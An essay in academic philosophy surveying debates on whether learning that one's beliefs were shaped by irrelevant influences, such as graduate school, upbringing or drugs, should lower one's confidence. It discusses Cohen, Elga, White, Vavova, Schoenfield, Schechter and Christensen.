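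White has therefore found a real difference between Moore and Russell, but it may not entitle Russell to remain confident. In an interview with 3:16 AM, the philosopher David Christensen imagined deducing a conclusion from premises he shares with his colleague Josh, who is much better at logic and rejects the conclusion. Christensen saw some truth in the objection that Josh's psychology has no bearing on what the premises entail, but he still thought he should lose confidence. Whether a conclusion follows is not a matter of chance, but people can be wrong about it, and Josh's disagreement is a good sign that Christensen has made a mistake.

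### The betting argument

Betting gives another reason to think Russell should not be confident. Suppose he always reaches a false conclusion with the drug and a true one without it. Each time he finishes reasoning, someone offers him a bet that pays £10 if his conclusion is true and costs him £30 if it is false. Anyone more than 75% confident should expect to profit from this bet. But if Russell takes it after each of 100 tosses, he can expect to win about £500 and lose about £1,500. He can work this out without knowing how any particular toss landed.

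White answers that a policy of not betting can be wise beforehand even though betting is rational afterwards. Beforehand, Russell has to choose one policy for both outcomes of the toss, and the bets he makes while drugged will lose more than the others win, though all the losses come from bets that his premises do not support. Afterwards, if he has not had the drug, his premises guarantee his conclusion, so a bet on it is a good one.

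This answer is consistent, but it does not give Russell much guidance. To bet only when his premises support his conclusion, he has to judge whether they do, and on the drug he will judge wrongly while feeling sure he is right. In other work, Schoenfield distinguishes the best procedure to follow from the best procedure to plan to follow. Believing whatever the premises support is an excellent procedure for someone who succeeds in following it, but a person who expects to fail half the time may do better planning to suspend judgement.

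Vavova gives a more ordinary case, called Primed. A volunteer watches a short video and then reads data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. She concludes from the data that they do, and buys her grandmother a puppy. She then receives an email saying that the video contained subliminal cues for half of the participants, and that all of those participants read the data the way the cues inclined them to. The experimenters cannot tell her which group she was in.

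Suppose she was in the other group and read the data correctly. Like Russell, she has evidence that supports her conclusion regardless of what was in the video. Vavova says that she still cannot argue that, because pet therapy works and she believes it works, she was lucky enough to escape the cues. This seems right, because participants who saw the cues could reason the same way and find it just as convincing. The case is difficult for White if he would let Russell use his conclusion to infer that he had not taken the drug.

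### Whether the worry comes from disagreement

White concludes that the distinctive part of Cohen's worry comes from disagreement. Chance does not explain it, because an education someone gets by chance can still be good. To examine a school's influence more closely, he contrasts Magic Grad School, where that influence works by magic, with Real Grad School, where it works as it does at actual universities.

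If Cohen would have rejected the distinction at Harvard only because of a spell on its gates, this has no bearing on Quine's arguments, since the spell would have worked however bad they were. If Harvard would have changed his mind by teaching him, he has more reason to worry, because intelligent people who study the question carefully can evidently reach the opposite conclusion.

In White's version of the case, which Vavova discusses, Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. White grants that this would undermine Cohen's belief, even with no Harvard graduates to disagree with him. But White thinks the best explanations of why it would do so still appeal to disagreement. Cohen knows, for example, that able philosophers can make a strong case for a false view, and that professors can sway students in ways that are not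 entirely rational. So if Harvard's professors would have persuaded their students, Oxford's professors may have misled Cohen.

Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, also argues that disagreement explains the worry, even in cases that seem to involve no disagreement. According to Vavova, he thinks disagreement can be evidence of error even when it is "arbitrarily absent". For example, if a university closes a department to save money, the objections its members would have raised are just as strong even though nobody raises them.

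Vavova agrees that disagreement can be evidence of error even when the dissenters are absent, but denies that it is the source of the worry. Even if every irrelevant influence comes with at least a possible dissenter, the two may occur together without the disagreement explaining the worry. She points out that if a dictator brainwashed everyone, or all human beings shared a bias, the lack of dissent would not be reassuring. If natural selection distorted people's values, there may not be any possible dissenters, because evolution might otherwise have produced nothing more complex than slugs.

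Vavova treats disagreement and irrelevant influence as two kinds of evidence of error that often suggest different errors. If two people get different answers to a sum, one of them has probably made a slip, but if people's opinions match their schooling, a systematic bias is more likely.

Her examples and Coin in the Head both show that an influence can be damaging even when nobody disagrees. Someone who learns about the coin should lose confidence even if everybody shares their opinion. It is less clear that Oxford was this kind of influence. The handout *Epistemology of debunking* is more sympathetic than White to the crude explanation that students simply follow their teachers. If that is how Cohen came to accept the distinction, he has reason to doubt it whatever people at Harvard think. If he weighed the arguments with ordinary care, most of the worry comes from the disagreement at Harvard,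 since learning something at a good university is not usually a reason to doubt it.

Even then, the origins of the opinions affect how much the disagreement matters. Suppose 60 Oxford graduates accept the distinction and 40 Harvard graduates reject it. If all 100 decided independently, the majority would be some evidence for the distinction. If each school determined its students' opinions, there would in effect be only two independent opinions, and the majority would reflect only how many graduates came from each school. So even if Cohen already knew who held which view, learning why they held it could still give him reason to change his confidence.

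### Endorsing one's own reasoning from within

White also thinks that a strict demand for independent checks would lead to general scepticism, a danger Elga raises too. A rule that people may trust a piece of reasoning only if they have independent reason to trust it would amount to the traditional sceptic's demand, which nobody can meet. White concludes that people must sometimes be able to legitimately endorse their own reasoning from within, which would preserve some form of the merits reply.

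Vavova thinks this conclusion is too quick. She asks only whether one has independent reason to think one is unreliable, not whether one has independent reason to think one is reliable. Most people have no such reason to doubt most of their beliefs. The volunteer in Primed has one because of the email. Cohen plausibly has one too, because he thought Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy. If there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, many graduates of one school or the other are wrong about it, and he has no independent reason to think the Harvard graduates are the ones who are wrong.

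A smaller risk of error may call for a milder response. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but does not justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that it can still be a good reason to investigate. In Yarandi's example, Jane has concluded from documents in a library that Catherine the Great sang Homer's poems in the bath. She then hears that forgers have replaced documents in one of the city's more than 800 libraries. If every library is equally likely to have been affected, the chance that hers was is no more than about one in 800. That is too low to make her abandon her conclusion, but high enough to justify phoning the library. The receptionist tells her that over 90% of its historical documents had been replaced before the receptionist started work there, which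 leaves Jane's conclusion with very little support.

If Vavova is right about Cohen, Cohen's risk of error is closer to one in two. He also has no equivalent of Jane's receptionist, because anyone competent to judge Quine's arguments learned from somebody how to judge them.

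## Breaking one's standards and acquiring different ones

Elga thinks Cohen should become less confident in the analytic/synthetic distinction if Oxford made him misapply his standards, but may keep his belief if Oxford gave him new standards and he applied them correctly. Elga expected readers to balk at the claim about new standards, and several philosophers have since argued against it.

### Elga's two graduate schools

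In a version of Cohen's story called Same Standards, Harvard and Oxford teach the same basic standards, but students at both break them by trusting the local experts too much. Harvard students accept Quine's arguments even when they have defects by the students' own standards. Oxford students do the same with the arguments of P. F. Strawson, who defended the distinction.

A graduate who learns this is in much the same position as a pilot like Schoenfield's. The pilot has worked out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and then notices that she is flying high enough to run short of oxygen. A lack of oxygen can make pilots feel more confident and relaxed than usual, so she cannot rule out impairment just because her calculation seems fine. She should become much less confident about the fuel, even if the altitude has not affected her and her answer is correct. Elga jokes that if graduate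 school worked like this, the American Philosophical Association should warn new students that the effects of their training mask themselves.

The pilot can see the problem without adopting anyone else's standards, because she already thinks that people short of oxygen are bad at tricky calculations. Since standards in Elga's sense are beliefs, her discovery is evidence that two of her beliefs conflict.

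In the version called Different Standards, the two schools teach different basic standards, and students apply what they learn perfectly. They agree with their teachers because they share their teachers' standards, not because they defer to them. A graduate who learns this has no special reason to think he has reasoned badly by his own standards, so Elga thinks he has no special reason to doubt his conclusion. Likewise, in the version of Nora's story without the feud, learning where she got her standard need not make her less confident in her verdicts.

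Few real graduates could tell which of these stories describes them. Schechter notes that, on Elga's view, how much confidence someone should lose depends on how much reason they have to think they broke their standards. Suppose Cohen thinks there is a 40% chance that he just deferred to his teachers, in which case his verdict is no evidence either way and he should be 50% confident. If he did not defer, he should be 90% confident. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 74%, so that is how confident he should be.

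### Chance of Error and Possibility of Error

Elga admits that he would feel unsettled even in Different Standards. He thinks the feeling comes from an argument he calls Chance of Error, which he compares with a much more general argument, Possibility of Error.

| | Chance of Error | Possibility of Error |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | At most one school's stance on the distinction is justified, so the graduate had at least a 50% chance of ending up with an unjustified one. | Some stances on the distinction are perfectly coherent and still unjustified. |
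| What the graduate lacks | He has no independent reason to think he got lucky. | He has no independent reason to think he avoided such a stance. |
| Conclusion | It would be unreasonable for him to be confident that he got lucky. | It would be unreasonable for him to be confident that he avoided one. |

Both arguments move from having no independent reason to having no good reason. Possibility of Error would apply to almost any belief, so anyone who wants to avoid general scepticism has to block this step. Elga does not say how to block it, but argues that whatever blocks it in one argument will block it in the other. If so, thinking about Harvard brings an old sceptical worry to mind without making it any stronger.

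This is too quick, because Chance of Error includes a figure that Possibility of Error lacks. Vavova's weaker demand, that people worry only when they have independent reason to think they are unreliable, blocks Possibility of Error, since a mere possibility is not such a reason. But if a one-in-two risk is such a reason, the demand does not block Chance of Error. So an answer to the sceptic might not solve the Oxford graduate's problem at all.

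Elga could reply that the graduate should not accept the 50% figure, because by his current standards, Oxford was clearly the better place to learn. But Cohen's time at Oxford did not change his view that the schools were equally good.

### The vat and the twins

The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Susanna Rinard each suggested a comparison with a case like Vavova's, in which someone tosses a coin to decide whether to put your brain in a vat. The comparison raises a problem for Different Standards. Saying how lucky you were to escape the vat would be feeble, and a graduate who is glad that the coin sent him to the good school seems to be saying much the same thing.

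Elga answers that people can step back from how things look to them, as they do when they put on tinted glasses or read the warning on a car's side mirror that objects may be closer than they appear. They cannot always step back from their all-things-considered judgements, which are what they think after making every correction they know how to make. This distinction is close to White's between Moore's hands and Russell's argument, but Elga supports it with a different case.

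Elga imagines twins, Jill, who believes in God, and Jack, who does not. Their parents confess that they tossed a coin when the twins were infants. As a result, Jill got a treatment that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive, and Jack got one with the opposite effect. The treatments also affect what the twins conclude about God after learning about the treatments. The parents show Jill a video of the toss and the injection, and an old newspaper with a headline about it, so she should obviously believe them. She will still end up with some opinion about God, and she should think that the coin helped to produce it. If nobody could reasonably hold an opinion while believing that a coin had determined it, Jill could be reasonable only by refusing to believe her parents. Elga finds this absurd, and concludes that it is sometimes reasonable to think that one was lucky to be rational.

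Jill seems able, however, to believe her parents and move to an opinion she would have held however the coin landed, such as thinking it 50% likely that God exists. The coin would then explain only her earlier opinion. Elga rules this out by supposing that the treatment also controls how she responds to the news. But it might do that by making her respond badly. If a drug made people dismiss all evidence that they had taken it, their continued confidence would not be reasonable.

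Elga's argument is more convincing when an influence has affected everything a person could use to respond to it, because the person then has no unaffected opinion to rely on. Neither Jill's treatment nor Cohen's education had such a broad effect. Jill can still judge videos, newspapers and the effects of drugs on other people.

### Schechter's demand for an explanation

Schechter, who commented on Elga's paper at a conference, thinks Elga missed a possibility. A person may have followed their standards fully in forming a belief, and those same standards may require them to become less confident in it when they learn about a certain kind of influence.

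Schechter argues that people do have standards like this. They think that some facts call for an explanation, and that a theory is worse if it has to treat such facts as accidents. If a friend correctly calls ten coin tosses in a row, most people would look for a trick, because the chance of doing that by luck is one in 1,024. Schechter thinks it is similarly striking when people are reliable about a whole subject. If they discover that their reliability could only be an accident, they have to doubt that it is an accident, that it is striking, or that they are reliable. In many cases they should doubt their reliability at least somewhat, and so become less confident in their beliefs about the subject.

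He supports this with a story about God. Suppose there are many coherent sets of standards for some subject, only one of them is correct, and God implanted yours. He may have given you the correct set because he is benevolent and wants you to know the truth. Or he may have chosen your set by tossing coins. If there were eight sets, he would need three tosses, and you would have a one in eight chance of getting the correct one.

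Schechter says he would find the benevolent God a lot less unsettling, and most people would surely agree. Elga's diagnosis cannot account for this difference, because with either God you know that other coherent standards exist and you have no independent reason to think yours are correct. But only the benevolent God would explain how you came to have the correct ones.

The explanation only has to be good by your own standards, even if it persuades no one else, so it is much easier to find than an independent check. It may be too easy. Someone with terrible standards might come to believe, by those standards, in a benevolent God who implanted them, and would find this just as reassuring. Schechter's test is better at identifying people whose own worldview leaves no room for such an explanation, such as Cohen, who could not easily say why he, and not his Harvard counterpart, should have ended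 up with the right view.

This dispute affects much more than Cohen's case. Mathematical Platonists believe that numbers exist outside space and time and do not cause anything. An influential objection, which goes back to Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field, is that Platonists cannot explain why mathematicians' beliefs match the facts about numbers. If Elga is right, Platonists can say that the match is luck and keep their beliefs, provided they have followed their own standards. Moral realists could say the same to Street. Schechter thinks Elga would need very good reasons to dismiss so many arguments at once, though he does not count this consequence of Elga's view as an objection in itself.

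Schechter makes one exception. Some philosophers think that nobody can rationally doubt their most fundamental rules of reasoning, because those rules determine how confident to be in anything, and nobody could follow a rule that required them not to trust it. Schechter neither accepts nor rejects this view. If it is true, someone who learns that such a rule is reliable only by accident may have to put up with the tension.

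Schechter's later paper *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief* explains more exactly why origins matter. Suppose an astrobiologist tells you many things about Jupiter's moon Europa, and you later hear that this person enjoys misleading non-scientists. Before, you could explain why your beliefs about Europa would be true by saying that an expert knew the facts and passed them on. That explanation is now much less plausible. Schechter contrasts this with a time he felt peckish, looked in his fridge and noticed that the bulb had burned out. His hunger had nothing to do with the state of the bulb, but learning that hunger had influenced his belief would not matter, because he could still explain the belief by saying that he had looked.

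Cohen's explanation was that he had understood Quine's arguments and seen that they failed. His discovery about Harvard weakens this explanation but does not refute it. People there had apparently understood the arguments just as well, so understanding them was not enough to see that they failed.

Schechter's account is difficult to apply to a single belief. Being reliable about a whole subject is striking, but anyone who guesses at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. Schechter acknowledges this and suggests several responses without choosing between them. One is that it is always somewhat irrational to hold a belief while thinking there is no satisfying explanation of how one got it right.

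### Permission to disagree

Chance of Error assumes that at most one school's stance can be justified. Permissivists, who hold that the same evidence can sometimes make more than one opinion rational, can say that both stances are justified. Schoenfield (2014) gives the fullest defence along these lines in *Permission to Believe*. Schoenfield wanted to answer on behalf of two religious friends who were troubled by the thought that they believed what they did because of the people around them.

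Schoenfield argues that the opposing view, on which a given body of evidence makes exactly one opinion rational, is implausibly precise. It implies that there is an exact number of black ravens a person must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. If the number were, say, 28, it would be hard to see how being rational could enable anyone to know that.

But the raven example shows at most that there is some leeway. Schoenfield needs a stronger kind of permissivism, on which one person can rationally believe a claim while another rationally disbelieves it on the same evidence. Rosen's example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs is more useful here. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has pointed out that people who disagree rarely share all their evidence. Schoenfield replies that palaeontologists get nearly all their relevant evidence from the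 same books and papers, and that facts such as where each of them buys groceries have no bearing on what killed the dinosaurs.

On Schoenfield's account, the palaeontologists can all be rational because they have different standards, and more than one set of standards is rational. Sally, an atheist, can accept that theists are rational without regarding her own atheism as arbitrary, because she thinks her standards are more likely to lead her to the truth. White had argued that a permissivist should be equally happy to study the evidence or to swallow a pill that implants one of the rational beliefs at random. Schoenfield says that Sally would refuse the pill, because it might give her a belief that conflicts with her standards or replace them with standards she trusts less.

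#### DRUG and COMMUNITY

In DRUG, a case much like Lucky Russell, you solve a logic problem and then learn that your teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to slip you a drug that distorts reasoning. Schoenfield thinks you should clearly become less confident in your answer. The reason might be that your belief may be irrational, or that it may be false. Both explanations support lowering your confidence in DRUG, since your belief is likely to be both irrational and false if you took the drug.

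It does make a difference in COMMUNITY. You grew up among religious people and believe in God after thinking at length about the arguments. You then learn that if you had grown up elsewhere, you would have rejected the same arguments and become an atheist. Schoenfield assumes that both beliefs are rational on your evidence, and that either upbringing would have given you rational standards. In that case you risked being wrong but not irrational.

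She therefore distinguishes two principles. Both ask you to set aside your reasoning about a claim and consider how you would be likely to do if you reasoned your way to it in your circumstances:

- Under Rational Independence, you should become significantly less confident if there is a significant chance that your belief would be irrational.
- Under Truth Independence, you should become significantly less confident if there is a significant chance that your belief would be false.

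Both principles give the right answer in DRUG, but only Truth Independence implies that the believer in COMMUNITY should worry. Schoenfield rejects Truth Independence because of another case. A perfectly rational caveman, with no community to influence him, concludes that God exists. He recognises that someone else could rationally draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If he sets his own reasoning aside, he has no grounds for expecting to be right. If 100 such cavemen split evenly on the question, 50 would be perfectly rational and wrong. Truth Independence would therefore require him to give up his belief, although nothing has influenced him. It would require the same of everybody whenever the evidence permits opposite beliefs, so there would be no cases left in which the evidence permits them. Schoenfield concludes that permissivists must reject the principle, and that the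 believer in COMMUNITY need not worry.

The argument is valid, but anyone who finds Truth Independence more plausible than strong permissivism can equally well reverse it and conclude that the caveman should not be so sure that God exists. Truth Independence has strong support, since most people's main worry about the drug is that their answer may be wrong. Strong permissivism is also controversial. White rejects it, and *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze 2022) offers a new argument against it. A weaker permissivism, which allowed one person to be 60% confident and another 70%, would not help in COMMUNITY, where the alternative upbringing leads to the opposite belief.

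#### The letter from Oxford

Schoenfield's view also oddly implies that people should refuse a pill that would change their standards but need not worry if they learn they have already taken one. White illustrates this with a student who has no opinion about the analytic/synthetic distinction but knows that he would rationally come to accept it at one of two universities and reject it at the other. When a letter offers him a place at Oxford, he learns which view he will hold, but it would be crazy for him to adopt that view on opening the letter.

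Schoenfield agrees, and says the student should not defer to his future self because that self will have different standards. In the same way, an atheist need not defer to a priest about whether Jesus performed miracles, even though the priest knows much more about the Bible. This explains why the student should not change his mind when the letter arrives. It is less clear why he should stop worrying once he has been to Oxford, since the only thing he gained there that he would not have gained elsewhere is a set of standards he did not previously trust.

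She is less sure about Cohen than about the believer in COMMUNITY. Beliefs formed early in life shape most of what people later think, so they are unlikely to conflict with people's other beliefs. A graduate student already has standards, and what he picks up from his teachers may conflict with them without his noticing. Cohen's belief may therefore be irrational, which would make his case more like Same Standards.

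This seems right about the risk of inconsistency, but it implies, strangely, that the most thorough influences are the least worrying. If a person's upbringing gave them both their religious beliefs and the other beliefs they would use to test those, it is not very reassuring that the two agree.

### Arbitrary standards

Vavova points out that permissivism allows for plenty of evidence of error. Even if many sets of standards are rational, people can fail to live up to their own. Someone who values consistency may hold inconsistent beliefs because of bias or poor memory, and evidence of this should worry them whether or not permissivism is true. Their standards might also be irrational. Only an extreme permissivist, who thinks all standards are rational, could rule that out, and hardly anyone holds that view.

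Another objection is that Schoenfield has only moved the arbitrariness from beliefs to standards. Simpson (2017) illustrates the problem with a bet in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*. Suppose Sally thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true but grants that it would be rational to think it only 20% likely. Someone offers her a bet that costs $1 and pays back $2 if the claim is true. She can expect to gain 20 cents by her own estimate, but to lose 60 cents by the other estimate, which she also considers rational.

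Schoenfield would tell Sally to rely on her own standards because Sally thinks they are better at leading to the truth. Sally can defend that view only by appealing to those same standards, but Schoenfield says that everyone is in this position, including people who reject permissivism. Simpson accepts this for the sake of argument and asks how Sally can then call her opponent's standards rational. She has to assess them by her own standards, and by that measure they are less accurate. Being less accurate looks like a defect, and people do not normally call a way of reasoning rational while pointing out its defects.

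Simpson admits there is no contradiction here, since a method can be reasonable without being the most accurate. A doctor might consider a colleague's methods reasonable even though his diagnoses are right slightly less often than hers. It is harder to consider someone's standards reasonable when they lead to the opposite conclusion about whether God exists.

His own solution connects standards with abilities. The fictional detectives Veronica Mars and Nancy Drew study the same evidence about a crime. Mars thinks it 70% likely that X did it and 30% likely that Y did, while Drew's figures are the reverse. Mars is excellent at spotting insincere witnesses, so she assesses each statement separately. Drew is not, but she is excellent at seeing what a large body of evidence adds up to, so she assesses the statements together. Each has worked alone for years and has a good record with her own method.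 Mars can then have a reason to use her method that does not imply Drew should use it too.

This works only as long as the detectives do not know too much about each other. Simpson accepts that Mars may have to move towards Drew's opinion if Mars finds out that Drew's record is as good as her own. But the people who most need permissivism already know that their opponents are as able as they are. The detectives' records also depend on past cases in which they found out who was guilty, and philosophers have no comparable list of solved cases about analytic truths.

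In a note, Schoenfield says that no rational capacity explains why a permissivist has standards that lead to the truth rather than some other rational set; it is "sheer luck". She regards this as part of what permissivists want to say, but if Schechter is right, it is a reason to be less confident.

### Caring about the truth

In *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, Schoenfield (2023) takes up the worry she set aside in her earlier paper, that a belief may be false. She asks what people who want the truth should do when they think they would have formed the same belief whether or not it was true.

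Someone who would otherwise be exactly 50% confident should avoid forming such a belief. A standard way to score an opinion is to square the difference between the person's confidence and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who stays at 50% always gets a penalty of 0.25. Someone who moves to 80% gets 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, which averages 0.34 if the two are equally likely. Moving to 20% has the same average penalty. So if a coin flip or a graduate school determines whether someone moves to 80% or 20%, their opinion becomes less accurate on average, unless the result is connected to the truth.

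But people who set aside a religious or philosophical belief are seldom exactly 50% confident in it. Schoenfield describes a prospective neuroscience student who has read a good deal about how the brain encodes smells but has no idea which of two theories is right. She would still have no idea after learning that one study had a slightly larger sample than she had thought, whereas if she had been at exactly 50%, even this would have tipped her one way. Schoenfield represents the student's attitude by a range of probabilities, perhaps from 10% to 90%, and argues that no familiar way of valuing accuracy gives the student a reason to prefer this attitude to every exact probability within the range.

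She applies this to someone who does not believe in reincarnation and realises that she would have if she had grown up elsewhere. When this person sets aside her belief and the related beliefs from the same upbringing, she finds she has no opinion. That state gives her no reason to give up her original belief, so she goes back to it. But if she is sure, even while in doubt, that reincarnation is more than 1% likely, she should not go back to being over 99% confident that it does not happen.

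This solution is ingenious, but it helps the doubting person very little. As Schoenfield acknowledges, someone in the same state of doubt could just as well come to believe in reincarnation. The person returns to her old belief because her upbringing makes it come naturally to her.

### What each view does for the merits reply

On Elga's view, the merits reply does not answer evidence that someone broke their own standards, because it assumes that they did not. It is a good answer if the influence only gave them their standards. In that case, the Oxford and Harvard graduates can both give the reply, and each may be entitled to ignore the other's.

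Schechter would also say that people who claim to have judged an argument on its merits should be able to explain how they came to be good judges of such arguments. They may use their own beliefs in the explanation, but they cannot just say they were lucky.

The merits reply works best on Schoenfield's earlier view, but even there believers can keep their belief only if they accept that those who reject it are just as rational. People who say they judged an argument on its merits often mean to suggest that their opponents did not, and they would have to drop that suggestion. On her later view, someone already in doubt cannot use the reply at all, because their assessment of the merits is one of the things they doubt. They can say only that a concern for the truth does not require them to give up the belief.

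Simpson's detectives are in a stronger position than Cohen because each can point to her record, which does not depend on her being right about X and Y. Cohen would need something similar, such as questions on which Oxford's way of doing philosophy had turned out to be right and Harvard's wrong. He would also have to recognise the right answers without relying on what Oxford had taught him.

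## What must be set aside for a check to be independent

Cohen cannot check his training independently of everything he believes, because he would have nothing left to check it with. It is hard to say how much he must set aside.

### Judging one's own case

Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, starts from the legal maxim that nobody should judge their own case. But people often have to judge how well they themselves have reasoned. In one of his examples, a medical resident who has been awake for 27 hours works out a drug dose from a patient's chart. He knows that lack of sleep makes doctors worse at this, so he needs to estimate how far to trust his answer.

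The resident could look at the chart, see that it supports the dose he chose, and conclude that he is reasoning well despite being tired. Christensen thinks this would be irrational even if the dose is correct, because the resident would be begging the question by relying on the reasoning that his tiredness gives him cause to doubt. Christensen therefore requires people to assess their reliability on a question independently of their reasoning about that question. The resident can use what he knows about sleep and medical errors, but not his inference from the chart to the dose.

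Christensen's *Formulating Independence* gives an example. A reliable source tells Alicia that exactly one of Karla and Kayla was born in May, and that either Kayla was born in May or both Layla and Lola were. Alicia works out that if Karla was born in May, so was Layla, and she is 99% confident of this. She then learns that someone has slipped her a drug. People who become highly confident about such puzzles while on the drug are wrong 30% of the time, and Alicia has had the same error rate when taking it at parties.

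Her reasoning happens to be valid, but if she could use it to show that the drug had not affected her, people whose reasoning was invalid could do the same with theirs. Christensen says she should think of herself as a measuring device and ask how likely her conclusion is, given only that someone with her record on this drug became confident of it. He thinks she should be about 70% confident, because that is how likely it is. An independent assessment can also raise someone's confidence. A hiker who puts the chance of rain at 50%, and then learns that she tends to be too optimistic about the weather, should think rain more likely than she did.

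Courts already rely on something similar. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue that the main goal of cross-examination is to produce higher-order evidence against a witness's testimony. A lawyer might establish, for example, that a witness was not wearing her glasses. She cannot answer this by repeating that she saw the defendant, even though it does not show that she saw a different man.

### Facts about one's reasoning

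Christensen's requirement bars people from assuming that their reasoning is correct, but it lets them use facts about how they reached their conclusion. Without this distinction, the requirement would be too strict.

Suppose two friends do the same easy sum, each checking it several times on paper and with a calculator. He gets 17, and she says she got 13. Even apart from the answer being 17, he has a reason to stay confident. Two clear-headed, careful and sincere people would hardly ever get different answers to such an easy sum, so one of the friends is probably joking or did not really check. He knows that he did check and is not joking. He could have said all this before seeing the numbers, so it does not depend on his having added them correctly.

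Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving object that people are sometimes right to rely on the disputed reasoning itself. In their example, a student takes a test that sometimes includes decoy answers. She first chooses C, then notices that C counts a 2 twice, and switches to A. Her friend, who is equally good at these tests, picks C. The student naturally concludes that her friend fell for the decoy.

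Christensen answers by changing the test so that correct answers that look like decoys are as common as real decoys. On this version, when the student has thought she avoided a decoy that her friend chose, the friend has been right half the time. Her mathematical reasoning is the same as before, but she can no longer dismiss her friend's answer. On the original test, then, she must have been entitled to dismiss it because people who seem to spot a decoy are usually right.

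Andrew Moon offers further counterexamples in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016). In one, as adapted by Christensen, a reliable source tells Boris that Peggy is at a party, and that if she is there, Quinn is unreliable about her whereabouts. Quinn then says that Peggy is not there. Boris seems entitled to ignore Quinn, although he apparently has to assume that Peggy is at the party to do so. Christensen replies that Boris need only note that a source he knows to be reliable has vouched for a claim and warned him about the person who denies it.

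The same distinction applies to the merits reply. Cohen may cite the care he took over Quine's arguments, which is a fact about his reasoning and some reason to trust him, but a careful student at Harvard could say the same. Cohen could also say that Quine's arguments are bad. A Harvard student would not say this, but Cohen may not assume it when he assesses his own reliability.

### Who can say they were lucky

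In Vavova's Primed case, a volunteer learns that hidden cues may have determined how she read the data on pet therapy. She cannot cite the data to show that she wasn't primed. But Vavova points out that one of the experimenters could properly say "How lucky that I wasn't primed!" about her own belief that pet therapy works. The experimenter knows that someone might have primed her, just as she knows that she might be adopted, but she has no evidence of either. The volunteer has evidence of a 50% chance that she was primed, and she should worry more if the chance were 70% and less if it were 30%.

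Facts about her own reasoning may make the volunteer's position worse. Suppose there were 100 participants, the cues all favoured pet therapy, and the 50 people who saw no cues split evenly on whether it works. Then 75 people concluded that it works, including 50 who had seen the cues. If she reached that conclusion, the chance that she saw the cues rises from one in two to two in three. But if all 50 people who saw no cues had also concluded that pet therapy works, she would have good reason to trust her conclusion whichever group she was in. So the experimenters could help her without revealing her group by telling her what the people who saw no cues concluded from the data.

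### Vavova's two principles

Vavova bases her answer to White on what she calls the Good Independent Reason Principle. Under this principle, to the extent that people have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about something, they must revise their confidence in it accordingly, as far as they can. The reason has to be independent of the belief in doubt and of the arguments and evidence for it. Being mistaken includes having a false belief and being irrational, unreliable or overconfident. Vavova adds "as far as they can" because people sometimes learn that something has distorted a belief without learning how.

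She rejects the No Independent Reason Principle, which requires people to revise their confidence to the extent that they lack good independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Both principles require the volunteer to become less confident, but only the one she rejects requires the same of people who have no independent evidence either way.

The No Independent Reason Principle leads to general scepticism. Someone who wants independent reason to trust her eyesight cannot use anything she has learned by looking. She could touch the objects she seems to see, but then she would need independent reason to trust her sense of touch. Suppose a sceptic suggests that she is a brain in a vat. She has no independent reason to think she isn't, because every test she could run would have the same result either way. The principle would therefore require her to lose confidence in nearly everything.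 Under Vavova's own principle she can keep her beliefs, because the sceptic has given her no evidence that she is in a vat.

The boundary between having evidence of error and having none is not sharp. Christensen imagines Alicia learning that her drug affects 30% of the people who take it, or 1%, or 0.01%. The last is hardly different from no warning at all. He and Vavova can both treat this as a matter of degree, but they still need to explain why somebody with no evidence about their own reliability should start from trust rather than doubt. Christensen tentatively answers that people are entitled to some confidence in their own thinking by default. The main support for this is that the alternative seems unworkable, because nobody can rationally base beliefs on a source they cannot rationally trust.

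### Drugged food and charismatic teachers

Vavova applies her principle to different versions of Cohen's story. In the version with two chefs, Cohen has good independent reason for doubt, because the even chance that he has been eating drugged food has nothing to do with Quine's arguments. He is worse off than the volunteer, who knows which of her beliefs to question, because any of his could be affected. If the drug stops his beliefs from responding to facts, he may also be unable to correct them.

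Cohen is in a better position if Harvard had the more charismatic teachers, say because Quine was spellbinding and A. J. Ayer, at Oxford, was a bore. If students tend to adopt the views of charismatic teachers, Harvard students were in more danger of following theirs into error. That would explain the split between the schools without giving Cohen any particular reason to doubt his own side. He might have learned about the effects of charisma in a psychology class at Oxford that he would not have taken at Harvard. Vavova says this would not matter, since what he learned there does not depend on his view of analytic truths.

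If she is right, people do not have to set aside their whole upbringing to check one part of it. Evidence from the same upbringing can still be independent of the belief in doubt. But Cohen should be careful with such evidence. A Harvard student might have a similar story about Oxford, for example that small tutorials make it awkward to disagree with a tutor. The class would also be less reassuring if Oxford's psychologists had taken all their examples of bad influence from Harvard.

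Vavova thinks the real Cohen had no such story. He could keep his belief only by repeating the tired resident's mistake. He would have to reason that the distinction is sound, that Harvard would have led him to deny it, and that he had therefore been wrong to regard the schools as equally good.

### When everything rests on the belief in doubt

In Vavova's last version of the story, all of Cohen's other beliefs depend on his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction, which depends on nothing else. To assess this belief independently, he would have to set aside all his beliefs, which would leave him unable to assess anything, including the evidence about Oxford. He therefore has no independent reason to think he is mistaken, so Vavova's principle does not require him to revise his belief. The No Independent Reason Principle would require him to revise it, even though he would have no beliefs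 left on which to base the revision.

This seems to favor the thinker who was influenced most. Suppose Ann and Ben grow up in a sect that trains children to accept its doctrine whether or not it is true. Ann's schooling is otherwise normal, but the sect teaches Ben to base everything he believes on the doctrine. When both find out about the training, Ann has to revise her belief in the doctrine and Ben does not, although the sect influenced him far more. So a sect could protect its doctrine from revision by shaping all of its members' other beliefs as well.

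The best defence of Vavova's principle is that it does not say that Ben is rational, let alone right. She says it does not cover errors that might affect everything a person believes, and other people can still see that Ben is unreliable. The principle is about how to respond to evidence, and people can recognise something as evidence only if they take other things for granted. If Ben set aside everything he believed, he would have no reason to accept the report about the sect's training or to consider it bad news.

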